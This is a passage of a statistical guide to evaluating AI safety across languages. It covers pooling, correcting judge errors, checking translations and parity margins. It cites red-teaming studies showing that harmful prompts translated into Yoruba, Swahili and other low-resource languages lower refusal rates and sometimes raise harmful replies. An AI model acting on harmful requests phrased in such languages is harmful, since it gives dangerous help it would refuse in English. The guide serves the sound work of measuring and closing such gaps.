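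If Swahili had 12 failures instead of 20, even the comparison of 12 failures against 1 would have a p-value of 0.0017, which is not significant after correction. The range for Swahili's rank would then be 1 to 20, so the data would not support any statement about its rank, even though its measured rate would be 12 times that of some other languages. If the team had named Swahili in advance, it would need only the 38 tests that involve Swahili, but 0.0017 would still be above the threshold of 0.0013.

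The same tests give a list of languages that could still be the worst, which is often the more useful result. If Swahili has 20 failures, the list is Swahili, Hindi and Telugu, but if it has 12, the list includes every language.

The exact guarantee was proved for polls, where each respondent picks one party. With equal-sized samples for each language, the coin-toss test is conservative. The package's more general method handles correlated conditions by simulating how large the biggest standardized difference would be by chance. But it relies on a bell-curve approximation, which is poor when failures are rare.

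### Choosing on one half and measuring on the other

A team that wants an unbiased failure rate for its worst language can split its 100 requests in half, using 50 to pick the language with the most failures and the other 50 to measure it. All versions of a request must go into the same half, so that no request used to pick the language is also used to measure it.

In the example where all languages fail 3% of the time, the highest rate in the first half averages 8.2%. The same language's rate in the second half averages 3%, the true value, and an ordinary interval for it is valid.

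Splitting the prompts in half makes the choice of worst language less reliable and the interval wider. If one language has a true failure rate of 10% and the other 19 have a rate of 3%, the bad language has the highest observed rate, with no tie, 82% of the time with all 100 prompts but only 56% of the time with 50. To use all its data, the team can swap the halves and average the two results. The halves may pick different languages, so the average describes whatever languages this procedure tends to pick. If the halves do disagree, that is a good reason not to name a worst language. If the team can run new prompts, the two-round screening described earlier is better because the first round keeps its full sample.

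### Partial pooling with a Beta prior

Unlike the methods so far, partial pooling adjusts the estimate for each condition instead of leaving it at the measured rate. If the failure rate is about 4% in 19 languages, a measured rate of 12% in the twentieth is more likely to overstate the true rate by chance than if rates of 12% were common across languages.

The calculation is the Bayesian update used earlier for a single rate, with a prior that describes how failure rates vary across languages. A Beta(2, 48) prior has a mean of 2/50, or 4%, and carries as much weight as 50 prompts. After x failures in n prompts, the pooled estimate is

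(2 + x)/(50 + n).

With 50 prompts, the data and the prior count equally, so each estimate ends up halfway between the measured rate and 4%.

| Failures in 50 | Measured rate | Wilson interval | Pooled estimate | Pooled 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 7.1% | 2% | 0.2% to 5.5% |
| 2 | 4% | 1.1% to 13.5% | 4% | 1.1% to 8.6% |
| 6 | 12% | 5.6% to 23.8% | 8% | 3.6% to 14.0% |

A larger sample moves less. With 60 failures in 500 prompts, the measured rate is again 12%, but the pooled estimate is 11.3%.

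The team doesn't have to invent the prior, because the spread of the measured rates contains the information it needs. Suppose 20 languages with 50 prompts each have an average rate m of 4%, and the standard deviation s of their rates is 3.9 points. Sampling noise alone would produce about 2.8 points, so the languages really do seem to differ. The weight of the prior, in prompts, is

(m(1 − m) − s²)/(s² − m(1 − m)/n),

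which comes to about 50. Multiplying by 4% gives the 2 in Beta(2, 48), and the remainder is the 48. If the rates varied no more than noise would explain, the formula would give no finite positive weight, and the sensible estimate would be 4% for every language. In the example where all languages fail 3% of the time, this usually pulls the worst-looking language most of the way back to 3%.

This shortcut treats the prior as known once the team has calculated it. A *hierarchical* model, also called a multilevel model, gives the average and the spread their own priors, so the intervals include the uncertainty about both, which is large when there are only a few languages.

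### Adding prompts to the model

The Beta model uses only totals, so it can't take account of requests that are hard to refuse in every language. The logistic mixed model described earlier can, and it needs only one change to pool the languages as well:

log odds of failure = average + prompt effect + language effect.

Both sets of effects now come from bell curves whose widths the model estimates. For example, if the average corresponds to a failure rate of 4% and the language effects have a standard deviation of 0.7, 95% of languages have failure rates between about 1% and 14% on a typical prompt.

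Pooling also keeps the estimate finite for a language with no failures. English may need separate treatment because developers often do most of their safety training in it, so there is little reason to expect it to resemble the other languages. A team can give English its own unpooled effect and pool only the differences between English and each of the other languages.

Software usually fits these models by drawing thousands of plausible sets of effects, which makes ranking simple. The probability that Swahili is the worst language is the share of sets in which its rate is highest. Gelman and colleagues used 1,000 such sets to compare US states' mathematics scores, and declared one state ahead of another if it scored higher in at least 950 of them. The states differ a lot, and the pooled model distinguished more pairs of states than the official comparison, which controlled the false discovery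 rate.

### HiBayES and its follow-up

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has built a software package for this kind of analysis. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the package on three sets of results. All three measure ability, so they are only indirect evidence about refusals in many languages.

The first compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reading and reasoning questions. The hierarchical model estimates 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning, and its overall estimate lies midway between the two. A plain average over all questions is higher, at about 78% (reconstructed), because most of the questions test reasoning. The hierarchical model's overall estimate is a better summary if both areas matter equally, but averaging the two areas' scores would give nearly the same number.

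Luettgau and colleagues also warn that ordinary standard errors are much narrower than the model's 95% intervals, but this is expected because a 95% interval extends almost two standard errors on each side. The ordinary 95% intervals (reconstructed) are 44% to 50% for coding and 83% to 85% for reasoning, while the model's are 44% to 49% and 83% to 85%. Pooling changed the intervals very little because the samples were so large.

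The hierarchical model also did not change the conclusions of the second example, where GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered questions from four benchmarks. Like the conventional tests, it found differences on DS-1000, a coding test, and BoolQ, a reading test.

The third example uses GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, with ten attempts per task from four models at various levels of reasoning effort. For most tasks, the attempts either all succeeded or all failed. A statistical model that gave each task its own success rate, drawn from a Beta distribution, predicted the data better than one that did not. By its estimates, more reasoning effort helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty and o1 on all but the hardest tasks. This example is the most relevant to safety work, where a model may refuse most prompts every time and fail repeatedly on a few.

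The follow-up, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (ICML machine-learning conference, 2026), compares four methods: simple confidence intervals, a bootstrap that resamples items, a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters, and the hierarchical model. It again uses question-answering benchmarks and an agent benchmark, and also examines the effect of having less data. Methods that ignored the hierarchical structure gave biased estimates that could suggest false differences between models. The cluster bootstrap's estimates shifted substantially with the amount of data, while the hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

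A stable estimate isn't necessarily accurate, since one that came entirely from the prior would be perfectly stable. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) checked accuracy by simulating tests of agents that operate computers. When the bootstrap resampled only the repeated attempts, 95% intervals covered the true overall score just 17% of the time. Coverage reached 95% when the bootstrap resampled every level of the data, including the tasks. That method has no prior, so much of the benefit comes from accounting for the structure of the data, which doesn't require Bayesian statistics.

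### Whether pooling makes correction unnecessary

Any protection a hierarchical model gives against multiple-comparison errors comes from pooling. Estimating all the parameters at once is not enough, because a model with a flat prior for every language does that too, and its results are just the unpooled rates. Luettgau and colleagues nevertheless say that a hierarchical model needs no adjustment for multiple comparisons because it estimates all its parameters at once, and the UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES*, a summary for general readers, repeats the claim.

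The size of that protection follows from a formula that Gelman and colleagues derive. When two languages have equally precise results, pooling multiplies the z-score for the difference between them by

1/√(1 + σ²/τ²),

where σ is the standard error of each language's estimate and τ is the standard deviation of the true values across languages. If τ equals σ, the factor is 0.71. Two languages with identical true rates then produce a false alarm about 0.6% of the time instead of 5%.

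They also simulated eight schools whose coaching programs had small and slightly different effects. Ordinary tests of all 28 pairs found at least one significant difference in 47% of runs, and the pooled model did so in 5%. Of the ordinary tests' significant differences, 63% were in the right direction, compared with 89% of the pooled model's.

That protection reduces power, although the paper says it doesn't do so in the way many corrections do. When the researchers doubled the typical size of the true differences, about 10% of comparisons were significant and had the right sign with the ordinary test, compared with 3% with the pooled model (reconstructed).

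Ogle, Peltier and colleagues (2019), in *Should we be concerned about multiple comparisons in hierarchical Bayesian models?*, tested the claim on 201,600 simulated datasets with 5, 10 or 20 groups. They made some groups exactly equal and counted how often the results showed a difference between at least two of them. Strong pooling kept such errors rare. With weak or moderate pooling, even slightly unequal sample sizes could raise the family-wise error rate above its intended level. Unequal samples are common in multilingual tests, where some translations fail review.

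These results are compatible. Gelman says Bayesian results are calibrated on average if the prior matches the real distribution of effects. Ogle and colleagues looked at the pairs with no difference, whose error rate such an average can hide. If τ is three times σ, pooling lowers the false-alarm rate for an identical pair only from 5% to 3.9%. This could easily happen in a safety evaluation that pools 15 similar languages with five encodings that break the model. The encodings would increase the estimated spread, so the languages would lose most of their protection against false alarms.

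A pooled model is a good substitute for a multiple-comparisons correction when the goal is to estimate every language's rate or decide where to test next. If the team promises at most a 5% chance of any false alarm, it still needs a correction such as Holm's, or a simulation showing that its model keeps that chance at or below 5% with the planned sample sizes.

### An unsafe language among safe ones

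Pooling can hide the condition that a safety team is looking for. With the Beta(2, 48) prior, a language with 30 failures in 100 prompts gets an estimate of 21%. If its true rate is 30%, the estimate understates a serious risk because other languages are safe.

The usual remedy is a prior with *heavy tails*, which allows for an occasional extreme value. In a logistic model, the team can replace the normal distribution for the language effects with a Student's t-distribution. A mixture of two Beta priors has a similar effect and is easier to calculate. For example, the team could assume that failure rates for 95% of languages follow Beta(2, 48) and that the other 5% could have any failure rate from 0% to 100%.

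| Failures in 100 | Estimate with Beta(2, 48) | Estimate with the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 15 | 11.3% | 11.9% |
| 30 | 21.3% | 30.3% |

The mixture still shrinks the moderately high rate, which could be partly noise, toward the average, but not the extreme one. With 15 failures, the mixture makes little difference because the data can't yet show which kind of language this is. More prompts in that language would settle that.

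Teams should also print the measured rate and the raw count beside each pooled estimate. A developer can then see that a language had 15 failures, and nobody can use the model to hide an awkward result.

### How much the prior decides

As with a single rate, the choice of prior matters most in small samples. For 6 failures in 50 prompts, a prior with a mean of 4% gives an estimate of 10.7% if it has the weight of 10 prompts, 8% with the weight of 50, and 5.6% with the weight of 200. Luettgau and colleagues defend the use of priors on the grounds that readers can criticize a written prior, whereas the assumptions in conventional methods are hidden. They recommend using mildly informative priors and checking, before fitting the model, that the prior implies plausible results.

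Their examples show why a safety team shouldn't copy a prior without that check. In the first two, the prior for the spread between areas has a scale of 0.1 in log odds, which implies that the areas barely differ. Those examples had thousands of questions, enough data to override the prior, but a hundred prompts per language might not be enough. If the spread between languages were 0.1 and the average failure rate 3%, the model would estimate a rate of only about 3.4% for a language with 15 failures in 100. The model can infer a larger spread from the data, but this prior pulls its estimate of the spread down. A scale of 0.5 or 1, which the GAIA example uses for several of its effects, would suit a multilingual safety test better.

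### Languages that are not alike

Pooling towards a common average assumes that the conditions are *exchangeable*, meaning that the team has no reason beforehand to expect any particular one to be worse than the others. This assumption is doubtful for languages, since models are trained on far more text in French than in Igala, and it is false for a mixture of languages, encodings and role-plays. Each of these three types of condition should have its own average and spread.

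For the languages, the team can add predictors, such as the amount of text available online, and pool each language's failure rate towards the rate predicted for similar languages. Suppose 15 well-resourced languages have an average failure rate of 2%, and five others, including Swahili, average 8%. If Swahili has 12 failures in 100 prompts and the prior has the weight of 50 prompts, pooling towards the overall average of 3.5% gives an estimate of 9.2%, while pooling towards 8% gives 10.7%.

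Such predictors work well for ability. In *DEPART*, Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026) fitted a hierarchical model to the scores of seven open models on 15 benchmarks covering 63 languages. Features such as script, language family and distance from English accounted for 79% of the variance between languages on understanding tasks and 92% on reasoning tasks. The strongest single predictor was how closely a model's internal representation of a language resembled its representation of English.

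Refusals may follow a different pattern. A model that understands a language poorly may fail to recognize a harmful request, but it may also be unable to give useful help. In Dahir's study, for example, most of Aya's Somali answers were incoherent or off-topic. A team should therefore estimate the effect of each predictor from its own safety data. Data from 20 languages can support one or two predictors at most.

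## Errors from judges and translations

The methods so far assume that the judge's labels are correct and that the translated prompts are equivalent to the English ones. Neither assumption is quite true, and unlike sampling noise, the resulting errors don't average out as more prompts are tested. If a judge tends to mistake safe Swahili answers for harmful ones, testing more prompts narrows the confidence interval but leaves the estimated rate of harmful answers too high.

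### How a judge can create a gap

A judge's *sensitivity* is the share of harmful answers that it labels harmful. Its *specificity* is the share of all other answers that it correctly labels as not harmful, and its *false-positive rate* is one minus the specificity. The failure rate a team observes is

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Suppose a model's true failure rate is 2% in both English and Swahili, and the judge catches 90% of harmful answers in both. The judge's false-positive rate is 1% in English but 5% in Swahili, which it handles less well. The observed failure rate is 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.01, or 2.8%, in English and 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05, or 6.7%, in Swahili. The judge's errors create a gap of 3.9 percentage points even though the model is equally safe in both languages.

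This gap is significant in the coin-toss test about 14% of the time with 100 prompts per language and 98% of the time with 1,000. With 1,000 prompts, a typical 95% interval for the gap runs from 2.1 to 5.8 points. Correcting for multiple comparisons doesn't help much, because the judge's labels really do differ between the languages.

When failures are rare, false positives cause most of the error in the measured failure rate. Out of 1,000 Swahili answers, the judge flags 67, and 49 of those are safe. The judge still labels 95% of the answers correctly, so high agreement with humans is weak evidence that the measured failure rate is accurate.

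A judge with the same error rates in both languages can't create a gap, but it shrinks a real one. The observed gap is the true gap multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). A judge can also hide a gap by missing more failures in one language than in the other. If the true rate in Swahili is 6% and the judge catches only a third of the harmful answers there, the observed rate is 2%, about the same as in English.

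Judges do vary this much between languages. In *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026), native speakers labeled 1,500 replies from five models in six African languages as harmful, refused or neither. GPT-4.1, as judge, chose the same label as the human majority 80% of the time in Swahili, 70% in Hausa and 57% in Amharic. Two newer judges agreed with the humans slightly more often on average, but neither exceeded 63% in Amharic. In the safety institutes' joint exercise, judge and humans disagreed in up to 18.9% of cases.

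### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If the team knows the judge's error rates, it can solve the formula above for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. It gives 2% for both Swahili, (0.067 − 0.05)/0.85, and English, (0.0278 − 0.01)/0.89. If the observed Swahili rate happened to be 4%, the formula would give −1.2%, which the team would have to report as zero.

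The correction widens the interval. Dividing by 0.85 adds 18% to its width even if the error rates are known exactly. Usually the team has to estimate them from human-labeled answers, and when failures are rare, uncertainty about the false-positive rate can far exceed all other uncertainty. With 1,000 Swahili answers and a false-positive rate estimated from 200 separate safe answers, the corrected failure rate has a standard error of 2.0 points. The team would do better to ignore the judge and have humans label a random sample of 200 of the 1,000 answers, which gives a standard error of 1.0 points.

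The correction is less attractive because a judge's error rates depend on which model wrote the answers, so a team can't measure them once and reuse them for every new model. Akinode and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, acting as judge, agreed with humans on 45% of GPT-4o's Igbo replies and 72% of GPT-5.2's.

### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* uses human labels from the evaluation itself. Humans label a random sample of the answers, the judge labels all of them, and the estimate is

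human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate in the sample).

Suppose humans label 200 of the 1,000 Swahili answers and find 3 harmful ones, or 1.5%. The judge flagged 5% of those 200 but 6.7% of all 1,000, which suggests that the failure rate is slightly lower in the sample than in the full set. The weight λ determines how far to adjust for this. The best weight for this judge is about 0.27, which gives an estimate of 2.0%. The judge's bias cancels because it affects both of the judge's rates equally. Giving the judge full weight would also produce an unbiased estimate, but its standard error would be 1.5 points, larger than with the human labels alone. Software therefore estimates λ from the data.

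How much the judge adds depends on ρ², the squared correlation between its labels and the humans'. Arawjo gives a formula for the number of human labels that the combined data are worth:

effective labels = human labels / (1 − ρ² × (1 − human labels / all answers)).

In the example, ρ² is 0.57 in English and 0.23 in Swahili. Two hundred human labels plus 1,000 machine labels are therefore equivalent to 370 human labels in English but only 244 in Swahili, where the team most needs the judge's help.

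The table gives calculated standard errors, in percentage points, for the Swahili failure rate with 1,000 answers. The uncorrected rate has a standard error of 0.8 points, but it is centered on 6.7% instead of 2%.

| Human-labeled answers | Rogan-Gladen, with separate safe answers | Human labels alone | Prediction-powered inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4.7 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
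| 200 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 500 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

To detect a true difference between 2% in English and 6% in Swahili with 80% power, a team with 1,000 prompts per language and this judge would need about 240 human labels in each language. Without the judge, it would need about 373, as calculated earlier. The judge saves about a third of the human labeling here, and less if the team also has to correct for 20 comparisons.

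### What evalstats found about judges

Arawjo's package, evalstats, applies prediction-powered inference to nine standard tests. In simulations with no true difference between conditions, tests on the judge's raw labels often found one. High agreement between the judge and humans, a common defense of such tests, did not prevent these false alarms. This agreement is measured by *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For yes-or-no labels, higher kappa meant fewer false alarms, but a judge with a kappa of 0.81, conventionally "almost perfect", still produced them about 37% of the time in one setting. On rating scales, the risk was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. The corrected tests kept the false-alarm rate close to the intended 5%.

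Arawjo advises correcting the judge's scores even when its agreement with the human labels looks good. A judge is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4, when the human labels give as much information as about one and a half times as many would without the judge. Below 0.2, it isn't worth using. By that standard, the Swahili judge in the example is barely usable. The humans must label a random sample from every condition, and for a paired comparison they must label the same prompts in each. As with the earlier trial runs, the team should tune the judge's instructions on separate answers.

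Arawjo also recommends at least 30 human labels per condition, with 15 as the minimum. Even 30 is too few for rare failures. At a 2% failure rate, a sample of 30 answers has a 55% chance of containing no harmful answers. In the English example, the judge and the humans would agree on all 30 answers 70% of the time, and the correction would then treat the judge as perfect. Arawjo suggests guarding against this by adding two invented answers to the labeled set, one false positive and one missed failure.

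It is better to have scarce reviewers read every answer the judge flags. In Swahili this takes 67 readings and removes all the false positives. If the team can collect 200 human labels, it can use the other 133 on a random sample of the unflagged answers to look for missed failures. The standard error is then about 0.6 points, compared with 0.9 for a simple random sample of 200. The sample of unflagged answers will usually contain no failures, so the team should report an upper limit for the missed ones (by the rule of three, 3/133, or 2.3% of the unflagged answers). It also has to weight the results itself, since evalstats assumes a simple random sample.

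Another approach includes the judge in the statistical model. The AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* describes Bayesian regressions that estimate both the effect the evaluation is meant to measure and the effect of using a machine grader instead of a human. For a multilingual test, the model would need a separate judge effect for each language, since a single overall effect would cancel out when languages are compared.

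All these methods treat the human labels as correct, but humans also disagree, and few datasets report how often. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) examined 25 Hausa, Swahili and French portions of safety datasets and found that only six reported annotator agreement for that language. If two annotators disagree on 3% of answers and the failure rate is 2%, the definition of harm needs refining before any correction will help much.

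### Replies that neither refuse nor help

A judge with only two labels, "refused" and "harmful", will mislabel a reply in which the model misunderstands the request or repeats itself. Such replies make the model look dangerous if the team counts everything except refusals as failures, and well protected if the team counts everything except harmful help as safe.

Akinode and colleagues added a third label, "deflected". On average across the models, deflections made up 6% of replies to harmful prompts in English and 20% in African languages. Refusals were 15.4 points lower in African languages, but harmful replies were only 1.4 points higher. Refusal rates alone would have made the safety problem look much larger than it did from the harmful replies. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, found a similar pattern in their single-message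 tests. Language clearly affected the type of reply, but its link with harmful replies was not significant.

In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) measured comprehension directly. They put together 400 harmful English prompts, 228 newly written about Nigerian situations, and had them translated into Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Six models answered each prompt once at temperature zero. Two native speakers per language judged whether each reply was harmful, whether it was helpful and whether it showed that the model had understood, and a third person settled disagreements. The published rates come from 2,160 replies, a 30% sample with 120 replies per model and language.

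| Model | Refused, English → Yoruba | Harmful, English → Yoruba | Understood, English → Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 47% → 1% | 18% → 41% | 50% → 72% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69% → 55% | 13% → 6% | 98% → 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% → 0% | 16% → 31% | 74% → 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% → 0% | 34% → 11% | 82% → 8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 34% → 1% | 13% → 1% | 99% → 8% |
| Aya 101 | 5% → 0% | 60% → 25% | 68% → 28% |

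GPT-4o Mini's refusals fell by 46 points, about ten standard errors if the samples are treated as independent. Its harmful replies rose by 23 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 12 to 34. The standard-error figure and the interval are both reconstructed. Sampling noise can't explain either change. Qwen3's refusals fell by 33 points, but its harmful replies fell too, because it understood almost nothing.

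Qwen3's 1% is therefore not evidence of safety. The model understood about 10 of the 120 sampled Yoruba prompts (reconstructed), so only about ten prompts tested whether it would help with a harmful request it understood. Even if none of those ten replies was harmful, the upper limit on its failure rate for such requests would be 26%.

The comprehension scores also have problems. GPT-4o Mini scored higher in Yoruba than in English, which is hard to believe. The annotators may have marked many of its English refusals as showing no understanding, since its refusal rate (47%) and comprehension score (50%) add up to nearly 100%. If so, they applied a different standard to Gemini, which refused 69% of the English prompts and got a comprehension score of 98%. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful replies to 11% of the Yoruba prompts but had a comprehension score of only 8%. It sometimes repeated the prompt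 word for word, and a repeated insult may have counted as harmful content.

Dividing the harmful replies by the understood ones compares different prompts in each language. The requests a model understands in Yoruba are probably the simpler ones, and it may refuse those more or less readily than the rest. A team can learn more by including harmless prompts of similar difficulty. If the model answers those sensibly in Yoruba, poor comprehension is unlikely to explain its low rate of harmful help. In any case, the results should show refusals, harmful help, harmless answers and failures to understand as four separate rates, so that readers can see which outcomes replaced the missing refusals.

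### One translation per prompt

In that study, a linguist corrected Google Translate drafts to produce the Yoruba prompts, while a native speaker translated the Pidgin prompts from scratch. A difference between Yoruba and Pidgin could therefore come from the language or from the method of translation. Similarly, when each prompt has only one translation, a gap between English and another language, such as Swahili, could come from the language or from the translator's wording. Another translator might have chosen a blunter verb or a more formal tone.

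Wording can matter a lot. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) retranslated Winogrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, into eight languages with an improved method, and models' scores rose by an average of 3.42%. Winogrande measures ability, so the effect on refusals could be larger or smaller. Marx and Dunaiski had several native speakers of the same language adapt prompts and hold conversations with the models, and the share of conversations that ended in harmful replies varied widely between speakers. But each speaker held few conversations, and some speakers were probably just better at persuading a model.

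The confidence interval already includes some of this variation. If one prompt happens to get a blunt translation and the next a soft one, the effects largely average out over many prompts. But a translator's habits don't average out, because they affect the whole set in the same direction.

### Checking translations

The easiest check is an automatic *quality score*, in which a model compares the translation with the original and rates it, which can reveal a bad batch. Onuoha and colleagues describe a safety dataset whose makers used the same process for Hausa and Swahili and set 70 as the lowest acceptable score. Swahili policy documents and Hausa conversations both scored 93, but Hausa policy documents scored 66, and the makers released them anyway. An average over the whole dataset would have hidden the low score.

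In *back-translation*, someone translates the prompt back into English and compares the result with the original. This catches a request that has lost its harmful meaning, but the second translation can add errors or smooth over awkward phrasing. A strict filter can also change the test, because the prompts that survive it are likely to be the simple ones. Marx and Dunaiski's back-translation filter removed most of their prompts. A team that filters this way must drop the same prompts from the English baseline.

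In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) studied harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. They had GPT-4o translate each prompt once, then compared the normal version of each of four open models with a version whose refusal mechanism they had disabled. The *safety cost*, which is roughly how often a judge found the modified version's reply more helpful, was generally higher in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai than in English, though not for every model.

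The translations' average scores on CometKiwi, a quality metric that runs from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.77 for Chinese to 0.83 for Korean. Native speakers rated 50 prompts in each of those two languages and gave them about 4.8 out of 5 for preserving the meaning and 4.3 to 4.4 for sounding natural. Yoon and colleagues argue that a 0.06 spread in quality is too small to explain the larger differences in safety cost. But CometKiwi scores and safety cost have different units, and nobody knows how much a 0.06 drop on CometKiwi changes a model's behavior. The human ratings are better evidence, at least for Korean and Chinese.

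They also translated the models' replies into English and had the judge compare them again. The safety cost moved by at most 0.07 for any combination of model, language and benchmark, and hardly at all on average. This tests whether the judge reads some languages poorly, but it doesn't test the wording of the prompts. A second judge, GPT-5.2, ranked the languages in the same order, although the gaps for Korean and Thai were about a sixth smaller. Both judges come from OpenAI and may share some biases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the first judge's agreement with native speakers (kappa of 0.63 to 0.66).

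Together these checks make it unlikely that bad translations or judging errors produced the whole pattern. They can't show how much the results would change with another equally good translation, because there was only one.

To find that out, a team needs more than one translator per language. Suppose the choice of translator typically shifts the Swahili failure rate by 3 points, and the true failure rates are 2% in English and 6% in Swahili. With 1,000 prompts and one translator, the standard error of the gap is 0.9 points from sampling alone, but 3.1 points when translator variation is included. If four translators each take a random quarter of the prompts, the full standard error falls to about 1.7 points, and the team pays for no extra translations. The team can also compare failure rates across the four quarters to estimate how much the translators differ, though four is a small sample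 for that estimate.

Having two people translate the same 50 prompts gives a more direct comparison because the difficulty of the requests cancels out. Paraphrasing the English prompts is also a useful control. If rewording them changes the English failure rate by 4 points, a 4-point gap between English and Swahili is weak evidence that the language itself matters.

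## Showing that no condition is worse

Developers often want to claim that a model is as safe in every other language as it is in English. A test that finds no significant difference doesn't establish this.

If the true failure rate is 2% in English and 4% in Swahili, the coin-toss test with 100 prompts per language misses the difference about 96% of the time, and the team could then report "no significant difference."

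The same problem comes up when developers compress a model to make it cheaper to run and describe the result as "near-lossless". *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) points out that a small enough evaluation can't detect any difference. Its preregistered plan ruled out interpreting a non-significant difference as equivalence.

### Reversing the null hypothesis

To show that Swahili is not much worse, the team first chooses a *margin*, the largest gap it is willing to accept. The null hypothesis is then that Swahili is worse than English by at least the margin, and the data have to rule this out. Statisticians call this a *non-inferiority test*. At the one-sided 5% level, Swahili passes if the upper end of the 90% interval for the gap is below the margin. (The interval is 90% because it leaves 5% at each end.)

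An *equivalence test* also requires that Swahili is not safer than English by more than the margin, so the whole 90% interval has to lie between minus the margin and plus the margin. The usual procedure is *two one-sided tests* (TOST), one for each end. Non-inferiority is normally enough for failure rates, because it isn't a problem if a language is safer than English. Equivalence is the right claim when a difference in either direction would matter, for example when a team wants to show that two translators' versions of the prompts give the same results.

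The table applies a 2-point margin to four invented results. The intervals come from Newcombe's method for independent samples.

| Prompts per language | Failures, English and Swahili | 90% interval for the gap, in points | Significant difference? | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 and 4 | −2.4 to 6.8 | No | Not shown |
| 600 | 12 and 14 | −1.1 to 1.8 | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | 200 and 260 | 0.3 to 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
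| 1,000 | 20 and 60 | 2.6 to 5.5 | Yes | No |

An ordinary report would describe both of the first two rows as "no significant difference", but only the second is evidence of parity. In the third, Swahili is less safe, but by an amount the team had decided to accept. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of logic puzzles in English and Korean, reports cases like the third row. All 12 models it tested for equivalence were equivalent in the two languages within a 10-point margin, although four of them had a statistically significant gap of up to 4.8 points.

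### Who sets the margin

A margin of ten percentage points may be reasonable for puzzles, but in a safety test where the failure rate in English is 2%, a language with a failure rate of nearly 12% could count as equivalent.

The choice of margin often determines the result. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared several ways of routing text inside a language model by the model's prediction error. With a margin of 0.02, 5 of 10 pairs were equivalent, and with 0.03 all 10 were. A developer that wants to release a model gains from a wide margin, so its evaluation team shouldn't choose the margin alone. People who answer for the harm, such as a regulator, an outside safety board or specialists in the type of misuse, should choose it before anyone sees the results.

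Capability research's ways of justifying a margin don't carry over well to safety tests. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) accepted a difference of 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, partly because this was about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores. For single answers with a 2% failure rate, 0.2 standard deviations is 2.8 percentage points, enough to more than double the failures. The paper's other reason was that human raters typically disagree by more than 3 points. In a safety test, that reasoning would justify a larger margin whenever the labels were less reliable.

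It makes more sense to choose the margin by considering what a gap of that size would lead to. If people send a model 10,000 harmful requests a month in Swahili, a gap of 2 percentage points means about 200 additional harmful answers a month. A developer might tolerate that for crude insults but not for help with a biological weapon. One evaluation may therefore need several margins, with a much smaller one for the worst harms. For rare failures, a ratio such as "no more than 1.5 times the English rate" can be easier to defend than a difference in percentage points.

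A team can also report the smallest margin at which a condition would pass, which is the distance from zero to the farther end of the 90% interval. For example, *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that its system matched Claude Opus 4.6 to within 7 points but not within the 5 points set in advance, so it claims near-parity instead of a match. Readers who prefer a stricter margin can apply it themselves.

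Researchers should choose the official margin before they know the results, even if they also report the smallest margin. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions in models that call software tools, added a 7-point margin at a reviewer's suggestion after its main results were known. All five comparisons passed, but the paper labels the analysis exploratory and says that nobody had independently established 7 points as negligible.

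### How many prompts parity takes

The sample-size formula is the ordinary power formula with the margin in place of the gap to be detected, and 1.645 in place of 1.96 because the test is one-sided. If the true failure rate is p in both languages and the margin is m,

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / m².

With a 2% failure rate in both languages and a 2-point margin, a non-inferiority test needs 6.18 × 0.0392/0.0004, or about 606 prompts per language, for 80% power. Wilson-type intervals are slightly wider than the formula assumes at such low rates, so 680 is safer. Showing equivalence in both directions takes about 840 by the same formula. If both languages use the same prompts and half of the English failures recur in Swahili, about 309 prompts are enough to show non-inferiority.

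With 100 prompts per language, even a perfect result is not enough to show that neither language is worse. If the model never fails in either language, the upper end of the interval for the difference in failure rates is still 2.6 points, because, as with the rule of three, seeing no failures in 100 prompts doesn't rule out a true failure rate well above zero.

All these sample sizes assume that the two languages are exactly equally safe. If Swahili's true rate is 3%, it is still within the 2-point margin, but by only 1 point, and showing this takes about 3,000 prompts per language. A team that expects small real differences should allow for them when choosing its sample size, or its test will usually be inconclusive.

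### When every language has to pass

A claim that none of 20 languages is worse than English by more than the margin involves 20 tests, but it needs no correction for multiple comparisons. The team makes the claim only if every language passes its own test at the 5% level. If the claim is false, at least one language is worse by more than the margin, and that language passes its test at most 5% of the time. Requiring the other 19 to pass as well can only make a mistaken claim less likely.

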